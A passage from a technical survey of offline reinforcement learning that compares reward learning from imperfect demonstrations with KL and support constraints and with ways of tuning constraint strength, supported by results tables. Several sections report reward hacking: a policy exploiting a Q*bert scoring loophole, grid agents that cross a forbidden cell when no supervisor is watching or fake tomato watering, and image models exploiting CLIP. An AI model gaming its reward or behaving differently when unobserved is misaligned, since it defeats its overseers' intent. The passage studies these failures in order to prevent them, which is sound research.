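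A worse demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. But the condition is hard to use because it partly assumes what a designer wants to show. The first term on the right is small only if the learned policy has nearly the same feature totals as the best policy. The second term depends on the largest error anywhere, which demonstrations don't limit. In the four-action example, the demonstrator's shortfall is 0.81, while the second term is 30.

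A constraint can make the condition easier to meet, because the derivation uses only the errors on actions that $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$ takes. With a floor of 0.01, the learned policy always takes B, as the best policy does. The learned reward has no error on B, so both terms on the right-hand side are zero.

Brown and colleagues also prove that rankings can reduce the ambiguity in the reward. If each comparison divided the space of possible weights at random, seven comparisons would shrink that space by 99%. They acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice.

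### Rankings made by adding noise

A fixed log usually comes without a ranking. Brown and colleagues get around this with **D-REX** (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which manufactures one:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone in the environment at several noise levels. At noise level 0.25, for instance, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
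4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, then train a new policy on it by online reinforcement learning.

The method assumes that the clone is much better than random behavior and gets steadily worse as noise increases. Tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games largely confirmed this. The learned reward favors features that become rarer with noise and depends little on features that noise doesn't affect. The method learns this reward from demonstrations alone, without human rankings or scores. The table compares the results using each task's own score as the true reward.

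| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. On Q*bert, its policy learned to exploit a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. That counts as success here only because the game's score is the true reward. On every game except Pong, D-REX also did better than a policy trained on a constant reward of 1 per step, so the learned reward did more than encourage survival.

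These figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The Hopper policy's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

D-REX also places no constraint on the final policy, which trained for a million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games. The results show how much a policy can gain from a reward learned from poor demonstrations when it is free to explore, but not how much it would gain if it had to stay close to the demonstrator. A designer with only a fixed log also couldn't run the noisy clones. In Pong, the unconstrained policy did much worse than the clone, so a constraint might have helped.

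### Knowing which features are good

A designer may know that smoother driving is better without knowing how much it matters. An early method by Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, uses this kind of knowledge. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, with no negative weights. Earlier work had matched the demonstrator's feature totals, which holds the policy to roughly the demonstrator's true reward. Syed and Schapire instead look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage:

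$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w\ \sum_k w_k\,\big(\mu_k(\pi) - \mu_k(\pi_E)\big)$$

The minimum puts all the weight on the feature that the policy improves least. If a policy is both faster and smoother than the demonstrator, it is better under any weights, and $v^*$ is positive. $v^*$ can't be negative, because copying the demonstrator gives zero, but it is zero if every gain in one feature requires a loss in another. The basic algorithm also has to know the environment's dynamics.

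Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, apply a similar idea to individual demonstrations. They start from the theory that people often settle for behavior they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. Their method compares a new trajectory $\xi$ with a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ on a set of costs $f_k$, such as a lander's tilt and its distance from the landing pad:

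$$\sum_k \max\big\{0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\big\}$$

This sum is zero when the new trajectory beats the demonstration on every cost by at least $1/\alpha_k$. The demonstrator should then find the new trajectory acceptable, however they weigh the costs. Demonstrations that the policy already beats by this margin add nothing to the sum, so training concentrates on the best demonstrations.

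The method learns no single reward. Its offline version reweights the recorded trajectories. In the table, T-REX uses the same cost features, and the scores come from each simulator's hand-written reward.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX | Satisficing, offline | Satisficing, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 194 | 70 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
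| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 164 | 195 | 268 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 671 | 2,657 | 570 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,283 | 1,535 | 1,626 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 526 | 90 | 1,461 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −75 | −310 | −25 | 193 |

The offline version beat the average demonstration on four of the five tasks with simulated demonstrators, but beat the best demonstration only on cart-pole and HalfCheetah. It failed on Hopper and with the human players, whose demonstrations are the most realistic. When the method could run new trials in the simulator, it did slightly better than the average human player.

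Shah and colleagues also describe what can go wrong when a policy maximizes a single learned reward. On cart-pole, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but with far more sideways movement than in the demonstrations. The official score doesn't measure this movement, but the demonstrator might care about it.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrators of different skill. The designer states how far each demonstrator's return could be from the best possible. A candidate reward remains in the *feasible set* only if every demonstrator is within its stated limit under that reward.

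Such a limit can rule out a reward that overrates an action. Suppose a designer knows that the demonstrator in the four-action example is at most 1 point short of the best. The learned reward that gives D a value of 5 would put the demonstrator 3.8 points short, so it is not feasible. If the rewards for A, B and C stay the same, D's reward can be at most about 2.2. That is still higher than B's reward of 2, so a policy that maximizes a feasible reward might still choose D.

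Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to making the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators together rule out every badly wrong reward. This method can also use data from demonstrators who are equally skilled at different things, where rankings don't help.

In one test, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, this gap hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewarded what the demonstrators did most often.

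A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each able to use one arithmetic tool. The learned scores ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Neither test measured the true reward of a policy trained on the learned reward. A low gap in the grid test doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a constant reward would have a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues address this by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. The designer also has to know the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance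 on validation data.

### The ceiling that the constraint sets

The constraint limits improvement even when the reward is perfect. In the four-action example, a policy that always takes B has a KL divergence from the demonstrator of $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2 nats, so the full gain of 0.81 requires allowing that much divergence. If the policy optimizes the true reward, a limit of 0.16 nats allows a gain of 0.35, and a limit of 0.52 nats allows 0.59. These figures are exact, whereas the earlier inequalities give only bounds. With the flawed learned reward, the best KL penalty yields a gain of only 0.12.

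The optimized policy cannot take an action that the demonstrator never takes. Suppose E is such an action, a fifth one whose true and learned rewards are both 3. A KL penalty rules out E because taking it with any probability would make the divergence infinite. Support constraints and quantilizers also exclude it.

A neural clone might accidentally give E a probability of one in a million. The KL-penalized policy would then take E as often as B only when $\beta$ fell to about 0.08, and by then it would take D almost every time. Forward KL permits E, but it permits harmful undemonstrated actions just as readily. The log contains no example of E, so E's learned reward of 3 is an extrapolation with no more support than D's reward of 5. A designer working offline needs other information to distinguish a good action the demonstrator missed from a bad action whose learned reward is too high.

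The policy can still produce new behavior by combining familiar actions. Shin and colleagues recorded a simulated robot traveling between random points in an open maze. A person then compared pairs of short segments and preferred those that fitted a counterclockwise circuit. The algorithm learned a reward from these preferences and used it to train a policy offline. The policy circled the maze indefinitely, although the recordings contained no complete counterclockwise circuit. In a small user study, all six participants taught the robot to do this.

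A similar test used 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. A policy trained offline on a preference-based reward balanced the pole for 111 steps, compared with 23 in the average recording. When the preferred behavior was spinning the pole counterclockwise, the trained policy did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the average recording.

Both logs were varied enough to include the necessary actions, and people's comparisons defined the goal. If the robot in the maze had only ever traveled clockwise, a policy limited to the recorded actions could not have learned to circle counterclockwise.

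## What does the constraint cost?

A constraint protects against errors in the learned reward. When the learned reward is right, the constraint only holds the policy back, and its *cost* is the true reward lost in this way. For a KL penalty, let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that results when the learned reward equals the true reward $R$, and let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the best policy that takes only actions the reference takes. The cost is

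$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}, R) - J(\pi_\beta, R)$$

We can see how much the constraint reduces reward in the four-action example by correcting the learned reward for D from 5 to −10. The best policy then always takes B and earns 2.

| $\beta$ | True reward if the learned reward is right | Cost | True reward if D is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
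| 0.5 | 1.78 | 0.22 | −4.26 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.01 | −10.00 |

The designer has to choose $\beta$ without knowing whether D is overrated. If D is overrated, the best $\beta$ is about 1.75. If it isn't, that setting yields 1.40, which gives up 0.60 of the 0.81 points available.

The constraint reduces reward by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*))$, where $a^*$ is the best action. This is exactly the penalty for a policy that always takes $a^*$, and $\pi_\beta$ does at least as well as that policy on reward minus penalty. The limit is $1.2\beta$ for B. It would be $6.9\beta$ if the demonstrator took B only once in a thousand choices, so the constraint can reduce reward the most when the demonstrator rarely takes the best action.

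### Good habits and bad habits

Suppose again that drivers roll through 30% of stop signs, but the learned reward now correctly scores rolling one point below stopping. The KL formula multiplies the odds of rolling by $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the policy still rolls through 26% of signs at $\beta = 5$ and 14% at $\beta = 1$. Reducing the rate to 1% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.27. At that value, if the learned reward wrongly scores an action three points above the alternative, the odds of that action rise by a factor of about 76,000.

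A penalty of any strength also preserves the demonstrator's habits that don't affect the learned reward. These can include useful habits, such as slowing down near a school, and harmful ones, such as tailgating.

The quality of the reference therefore matters a lot. Hu and colleagues cloned the best, middle and worst 5% of the trajectories in four logs from simulated walking robots, then ran the same algorithm with each clone as the reference. On every log, the policies kept close to the best clone did better than those kept close to the worst, though each policy at least roughly matched its own reference. The rewards were hand-written, but a designer without the true reward would have to pick the best 5% by learned reward, as a quantilizer does.

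They also trained policies in a small grid where the goal was up and to the right, but the demonstrator moved down or left 80% of the time. Because the demonstrator moved down four times as often as up, a KL-penalized policy is more likely to move up than down only if up's value is higher by more than $\beta\log 4$, or $1.39\beta$. With a strong penalty, the policy did poorly even though the logged data contained the shortest path. A support constraint would avoid this problem, which comes from matching how often the demonstrator took each action.

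### One strength for every state

A single $\beta$ gives up reward unnecessarily when the demonstrator is consistent in some states and erratic in others. Suppose a driver on a narrow bridge swerves 0.1% of the time and otherwise keeps to the lane, and the learned reward wrongly scores swerving five points above keeping to the lane. Keeping the swerves below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 2.16. On an open road, the same driver picks at random among ten speeds, and the learned reward correctly scores one of them a point above the rest. At $\beta = 2.16$, the policy chooses that speed only 15% of the time. With a separate $\beta$ of 0.2 for the open road, it would choose that speed 94% of the time.

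*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) calls such logs *heteroskedastic*, meaning that the demonstrator's variability differs between states. It finds that penalties on the whole action distribution can be highly ineffective on these logs because their strength doesn't adjust from state to state. It proposes reweighting the data so that the penalty acts more like a support constraint. The reweighting requires fitting an additional distribution.

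Another approach varies the strength directly. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, start from an exact formula for a policy's improvement over the demonstrator $\pi_E$:

$$J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_E,R) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is how often the new policy visits each state, and $A$ is the advantage, as in weighted cloning. The log contains the demonstrator's states instead, so they weight each logged state by the ratio $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$. They then add a penalty on actions the demonstrator rarely takes. Dividing by $w(s)$ leaves this objective in each state:

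$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{w(s)}\log\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The penalty is weaker in states that the new policy visits more often than the demonstrator did. On simulated robots with hand-written rewards, the method matched or beat the leading methods of the time.

When the reward is flawed, this rule can leave the penalty too weak where it is needed. SPOT's penalty has the same form, and in the four-action example it excludes D only at weights above 0.53. If the policy reaches this decision twice as often as the demonstrator did, a weight of 1 falls to 0.5 and the policy switches from B to D. An occupancy penalty is instead larger in states that the policy visits unusually often.

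*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) trains a network to set the constraint's strength in each state. The strength falls when the policy gives the recorded actions more probability than a threshold, and rises when it gives them less. The threshold depends on the policy's own distribution. This rule checks only the recorded actions, so a flexible policy could satisfy it while giving some probability to an unrecorded harmful action. Forward KL has a similar weakness.

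A reward learned from the same demonstrations may also fail to separate good actions from bad ones. If a driver picks among ten speeds at random, a softmax model rates all ten as equally good. Loosening the penalty in that case gains nothing unless the reward contains information from elsewhere, such as a ranking or data from similar states.

### When no single strength works

In some tasks, even a designer who knew the true reward could not find a suitable strength for the constraint. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with three policies per task. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the task and served as the reference. The *hacking* policy trained on the flawed observed reward, and the *oracle* policy trained on the true reward.

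Write $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ for their observed returns, and $D_H$ and $D_O$ for how far the hacking and oracle policies are from the frozen one. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ ranks the oracle above the frozen policy only if

$$\lambda < \frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O}$$

It ranks the oracle above the hacking policy, when the hacking policy is further from the reference, only if

$$\lambda > \frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O}$$

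Suppose the frozen policy earns 10, the oracle earns 20 at a distance of 5, and the hacking policy earns 50 at a distance of 6. After the penalty, the oracle beats the frozen policy only if $\lambda$ is below 2 and beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 30, so no single $\lambda$ works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 30, any $\lambda$ between 1.2 and 2 would work. A single $\lambda$ therefore works only if the exploit is much further from the reference than the good behavior is, or earns only slightly more reward.

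They used four grid tasks with hand-written rewards, none inferred from demonstrations:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom pays a spurious 5 points.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the observed reward punishes this only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the observed reward for a rock 10 instead of −1, while a diamond is worth 1.

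The table gives the share of ten training seeds for which some $\lambda$ satisfied both conditions. The algorithm learns action values, so the researchers converted these to policies in two ways, with a softmax and by taking the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The divergences compare occupancy measures.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
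|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable constraint strength existed in 42 of the 160 cases, none of them in Rocks and Diamonds. Even where every seed had a suitable strength, the same value might not have worked for all seeds.

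The test only ranks finished policies, and nobody trained a policy under the penalty. Training under it might have found a fourth policy that improved on the reference without exploiting the reward, even if it fell short of the oracle. Laidlaw and colleagues got a large improvement from an occupancy penalty in a similar tomato-watering task, but in their pandemic task the best constrained policy performed far worse than one trained on the true reward. The results for Absent Supervisor also depend heavily on how the values are converted into a policy.

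A constraint is not always necessary. In another test, Opryshko and colleagues fitted a reward model to observed rewards from data without exploits, then trained a policy on the frozen model with neither a penalty nor their own filter. The policy matched the oracle in five of seven tasks, so a constraint could only have reduced performance there. In Absent Supervisor, however, the policy exploited the model and its true performance fell sharply.

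### Costs measured in image generators

Recent work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, measures the constraint's drawback more directly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw a requested number of objects. They trained it on requests for one to nine objects and also tested it on requests for 10 and 11. Every run had 2,000 training steps.

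| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The reward closely matches the goal of drawing the right number, so most of the drop in accuracy is a real loss, although the figures don't measure image quality. Part of the drop may come from slower learning, which longer training could make up for. The weaker penalty barely reduced accuracy on the larger numbers.

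Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, added a KL penalty to their own method for training image generators. The penalty reduced exploitation but also limited the model's performance, which did not match that of the unpenalized version. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption, both to train the generator and to measure its reward, so the result shows that the penalty lowers the attainable *learned* reward. Some of the lost score may not have reflected a better fit to the prompt. Neupane and colleagues note, for example, that CLIP may give a high score to cooked chicken beside a chessboard when the prompt is "chicken playing chess".

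### Penalizing only where the reward is doubtful

If only some actions have unreliable rewards, the designer can try to penalize only those. Suppose the penalty in the four-action example applies only when the policy takes D. At $\beta = 2$, the best policy takes D with probability $0.001\,e^{3/2-1}$, or 0.16%, and takes B the rest of the time. It earns 1.98, compared with 1.30 under the ordinary penalty. But if the designer mistakenly flags C instead of D, the policy always takes D and earns −10.

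He et al. identify images with doubtful rewards by comparing reward models. For each image, they compute the share of other images in the batch that it outscores on the training reward, then subtract its average share on two other reward models. A large difference means that the training reward ranks the image much higher than the other two models do. They apply the KL penalty only to the 10% or so of images with the largest differences. They also update the reference model during training and give extra credit to good images that differ from the others.

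The next table shows the results of using a rule-based reward to train a model to follow complex prompts. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training, is the best available stand-in for the true reward.

| Training | Training reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
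| Selective penalty and moving reference | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| The same, with credit for diversity | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective method recovered all of the training reward lost under the ordinary penalty, but it protected less against reward exploitation. Its HPSv3 score fell below the untrained model's, which counts as mild exploitation if HPSv3 is the true reward, while the ordinary penalty raised both the training reward and the HPSv3 score. The selective method improved on the untrained model on three of the other four outside measures, but two of those three were the reward models used to decide which images to penalize.

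On a second task, drawing legible text, the untrained model's HPSv3 score was 9.70. The full method scored 9.75 after 600 steps but 9.51 after 1,400, even though its training reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96. The selective penalty therefore slowed exploitation but didn't stop it.

He et al. acknowledge that their method depends on having other reward models. A designer with only demonstrations could fit several rewards to the same log and penalize actions the rewards disagree on. This would miss any errors the rewards share, and they might well share errors about actions missing from the log.

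### Moving the reference

Moving the reference to the current policy removes the penalty on improvements already made. As shown earlier, $k$ stages at strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as one stage at $\beta/k$, so in theory moving the reference just weakens the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference made a difference in practice. They trained a language model with one billion parameters to summarize online posts. The reward was learned from the preferences of a larger "gold" reward model, which again stood in for the true reward. One run used a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$, and the other used $\beta = 0.3$ and reset the reference every 200 steps. They calculated that both runs should reach the same optimum after 1,200 steps. At that point the learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher in the run with resets.

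They attribute this to the path training takes. Within each stage, the learned reward rose and then leveled off. Further training moved the policy to a region where small parameter changes affected the reward less and the reward model was more accurate. The next stage started from that region. To check this explanation, they kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ in steps so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This beat a constant $\beta$ but did not beat the resets.

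The table shows how often each policy beat a reference answer. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers to general instructions.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
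| General instructions | Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a great deal in three of the four summarization tests, but hardly at all on general instructions, where the largest model did worse with resets than without them. They also require many more training steps.

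Because resets let the policy drift away from the demonstrator, the designer also has to choose the number of stages. He et al. reset the reference whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. If an overrated action pulls the policy away quickly, the reset comes sooner and cancels the penalty that was restraining it.

Hu and colleagues limited this drift by keeping a penalty for departing from the original data. Giving the data most of the weight helped early in training but held back the final policy, while giving it very little sometimes led to poor final performance. They mostly gave the moving reference 50% or 70% of the weight. Apart from the moving reference, their method is the same as TD3+BC, so comparing the two roughly measures how much a fixed reference lowers performance when the reward is correct. The scores below use hand-written rewards and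 add up results from several logs, each on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Logs | TD3+BC | With a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Three walking robots, random policy | 21 | 65 |
| Three walking robots, mediocre policy | 191 | 249 |
| Three walking robots, expert | 315 | 319 |
| Six mazes | 164 | 416 |

Keeping the policy close to an expert demonstrator barely reduced performance. The reduction was much larger with poor demonstrators and in the mazes, where the policy has to join parts of different trajectories.

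These gains depend on correct rewards. A second version of the method trains two policies and uses the one with the higher estimated value as the reference. If the learned reward is flawed, the reference could be the policy that exploits the reward more.

A designer can also weaken the constraint gradually during training. *ANCHOR* (2026) studies policies that train offline and then continue with new trials, and it compares constant cloning penalties with ones that decline steadily to zero. The results show a tradeoff between retaining old skills and adapting to new data, but they don't show that a stronger penalty is always worse. Reducing the penalty makes sense when new trials return the true reward, because they can expose mistakes that the penalty used to guard against. A designer who has only a fixed log can't catch mistakes this way.

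## How can the strength be chosen without the true reward?

In the four-action example, the best $\beta$ is about 1.75, but we can tell only because we know the true reward. A designer with only demonstrations must rank candidate strengths by another score. The two easiest scores to compute favor opposite extremes of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Learned reward | Average log-likelihood of demonstrations | True reward |
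|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (demonstrator) | 1.21 | −0.90 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.28 | −0.91 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.40 | −0.95 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.66 | −1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | −2.25 | −4.26 |

Choosing the strength by learned reward selects the weakest penalty. Subtracting the penalty doesn't help, because the penalized score also rises, from 1.21 at the top of the table to 1.88 at the bottom. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that changing the strength changes the objective, so penalized scores at different strengths aren't comparable. A very strong penalty can make the learning problem trivial, because the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data.

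Choosing the strength by likelihood on held-out demonstrations favors pure copying. The expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the forward KL divergence from the demonstrator, so no policy can score higher than an exact copy. A policy that always takes B, the best action, gives zero probability to 70% of the demonstrations, so it gets the worst possible score.

Held-out prediction error can be a poor guide even when the goal is only to imitate. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, ranked robot policies saved at 12 points during training on eight simulated tasks. Mean squared error on held-out demonstrations had an average correlation of −0.22 with the success rate. Their own score, which also needs no reward, reached 0.83. It ignores deviations smaller than the usual differences between successful actions in similar states. A larger deviation lowers the score for that step and every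 later one, because the policy may never reach the later recorded states.

For instance, if the tolerance is 2 cm, a deviation of 1 cm does not lower the score, and one of 4 cm multiplies it by 0.37 from then on. In an otherwise perfect run of 100 steps, the average score is 0.42 if the 4 cm deviation happens at step 10 and 0.93 if it happens at step 90. A designer could use the score to reject policies that leave the demonstrated range, but the score does not reward improvements on the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues also used it to rank stages of training, not strengths of a constraint.

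### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that another policy produced. One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed and trains a value network toward

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$$

The policy's score is its average estimated value in the log's starting states. If the rewards in the log are learned, the score estimates the return under the learned reward. In the four-action example, perfect estimates would match the learned-reward column, so the weakest penalty would score highest and be selected.

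Paine, Paduraru and colleagues tested the method with true reward labels in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For each simulated task, they trained 256 policies using behavior cloning, a form of weighted cloning, and D4PG, which has no constraint. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to check the rankings.

Nearly all the values the algorithms learned during training were too high, especially D4PG's. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst. Fitted Q-evaluation reduced the overestimation. On most tasks, its rankings of the cloned and weighted-cloned policies correlated above 0.9 with the true rankings, but it still ranked D4PG's policies inaccurately on the humanoid tasks.

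Policies near the data are therefore easier to rank, at least when the reward is correct. The study provides less evidence about how to choose a strength, because it tested only two values of the weighting parameter, 0.1 and 10. Fitted Q-evaluation also has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

Another method, importance sampling, multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the demonstrator's, then averages the results. If the log in the four-action example lacks D, this method counts D as worth zero, and $\beta = 1$ gets the highest score of the strengths in the table, about 1.48. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the ranking of actions, but it makes every logged reward negative. D still counts as zero, so the highest score goes to $\beta = 0.5$, whose policy takes D half the time.

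*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods meant to remove the need for online tuning. SOReL fits an ensemble of models to the recorded transitions and rewards, trains a policy across them, and predicts the policy's return from the median result. Its average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q-evaluation. TOReL uses the same kind of predictions to tune other offline algorithms, and it matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation. But the recorded rewards were correct. If they came from a learned reward instead, every model in the ensemble would learn the same mistakes, so agreement between the models would not be evidence about the true reward.

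### How many policies can the designer try?

Many published strengths were tuned in the real environment. For example, *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) tunes the cloning coefficient of one of its baselines separately for each group of tasks. Such a number may not suit a new task, because it was chosen through trials on other tasks. This matters because the BRAC experiments showed that results can depend more on tuning than on the type of divergence.

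*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) measures how much this tuning contributes. It reports the expected true score of the best of $B$ trained policies, which are picked at random and each tested in the environment. On Hopper, with a known reward, conservative Q-learning reached 2,832 when the designer could test all 30 of its settings, versus 2,179 for behavior cloning with three settings. With only one test, cloning scored slightly higher, at 1,794 versus 1,773, and it stayed ahead with up to four tests.

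Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared ways of choosing which policies to test. Choosing the policy whose actions were closest to the logged actions often did reasonably well, and choosing at random sometimes did best. They suspect that choosing the closest policy acts as an extra constraint after training. But this method can't find the best strength in the four-action example, because it always selects the strongest penalty.

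*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) counts individual episodes instead, because one episode gives only a noisy measure of a policy. Under this test, no algorithm did best on every dataset. Three algorithms that learn a dynamics model failed to beat cloning on any dataset other than the walking-robot ones, however many episodes the designer could use for tuning. CLARE and Offline ML-IRL also depend on dynamics models, and their main tests used walking robots, so they may have the same weakness on other tasks.

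More episodes could make the choice worse at first. On one Hopper dataset, some policies had lower average scores than the best policies but higher maximum scores. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. The chance of preferring a distractor increased as the designer tried each policy for the first time.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem. In the four-action example, the policy for $\beta = 1$ takes D 3.6% of the time, so a designer who runs it ten times has a 69% chance of never seeing D. In that case, it looks better than the policy for $\beta = 2$. To have a 95% chance of seeing D at least once, the designer needs 81 trials at $\beta = 1$ and about 470 at $\beta = 2$.

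### Defaults and adaptive strengths

The simplest choice without any testing is a default that adjusts for the scale of the reward, such as $\alpha = 2.5$ in TD3+BC. This assumes that a balance that worked on the benchmark suits the new task, which is risky. In *ANCHOR*, which trains with new trials after an offline stage, a larger cloning weight that declined during training made results much more stable on a simulated kitchen and a pen-turning robot hand, but worsened them in a large maze.

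Rescaling the reward changes the strength of the constraint, so testing different reward scales also tests different strengths. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), which gets its reward from examples of expert behavior, used a scale of 1.25 throughout. Results were generally robust to other values, but a scale of 2 caused a large drop in performance in one maze task.

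Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the strength change during training. Their method, ASPC, repeats two steps:

1. Update the TD3+BC policy using the current $\alpha$.
2. Adjust $\alpha$ to improve the balance between value and cloning after that update, with penalties for large changes in the average value and in the distance from the logged actions.

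Its own settings stayed the same on all 39 datasets. The table gives average scores for three groups of these datasets. ReBRAC, Tarasov and colleagues' updated version of TD3+BC, uses separate settings for each dataset.

| Datasets | TD3+BC, fixed $\alpha$ | ReBRAC, tuned per dataset | ASPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 70.7 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Simple mazes | 68.9 | 96.7 | 147.2 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 35.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 |

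A single configuration of ASPC did about as well as tuning for each dataset, or better. But these tests used D4RL datasets, which log the true reward. With a learned reward, any errors in it would also affect the values that guide $\alpha$. ASPC also slows the policy's movement without capping its total distance from the data, and its theoretical guarantee concerns return under the reward the designer supplies.

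Adaptive methods still need a starting value. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a coefficient that regularizes one of its two actors. Adaptation raised the average score in the four-legged robot's mazes from 23.8 to 38.5 when the coefficient started at 1, and the score reached 70.0 when it started at 5.

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of healthcare data, mentions earlier work that used gradients to tune a single setting, the extent of KL regularization. It also notes that an algorithm's training loss ranks policies poorly.

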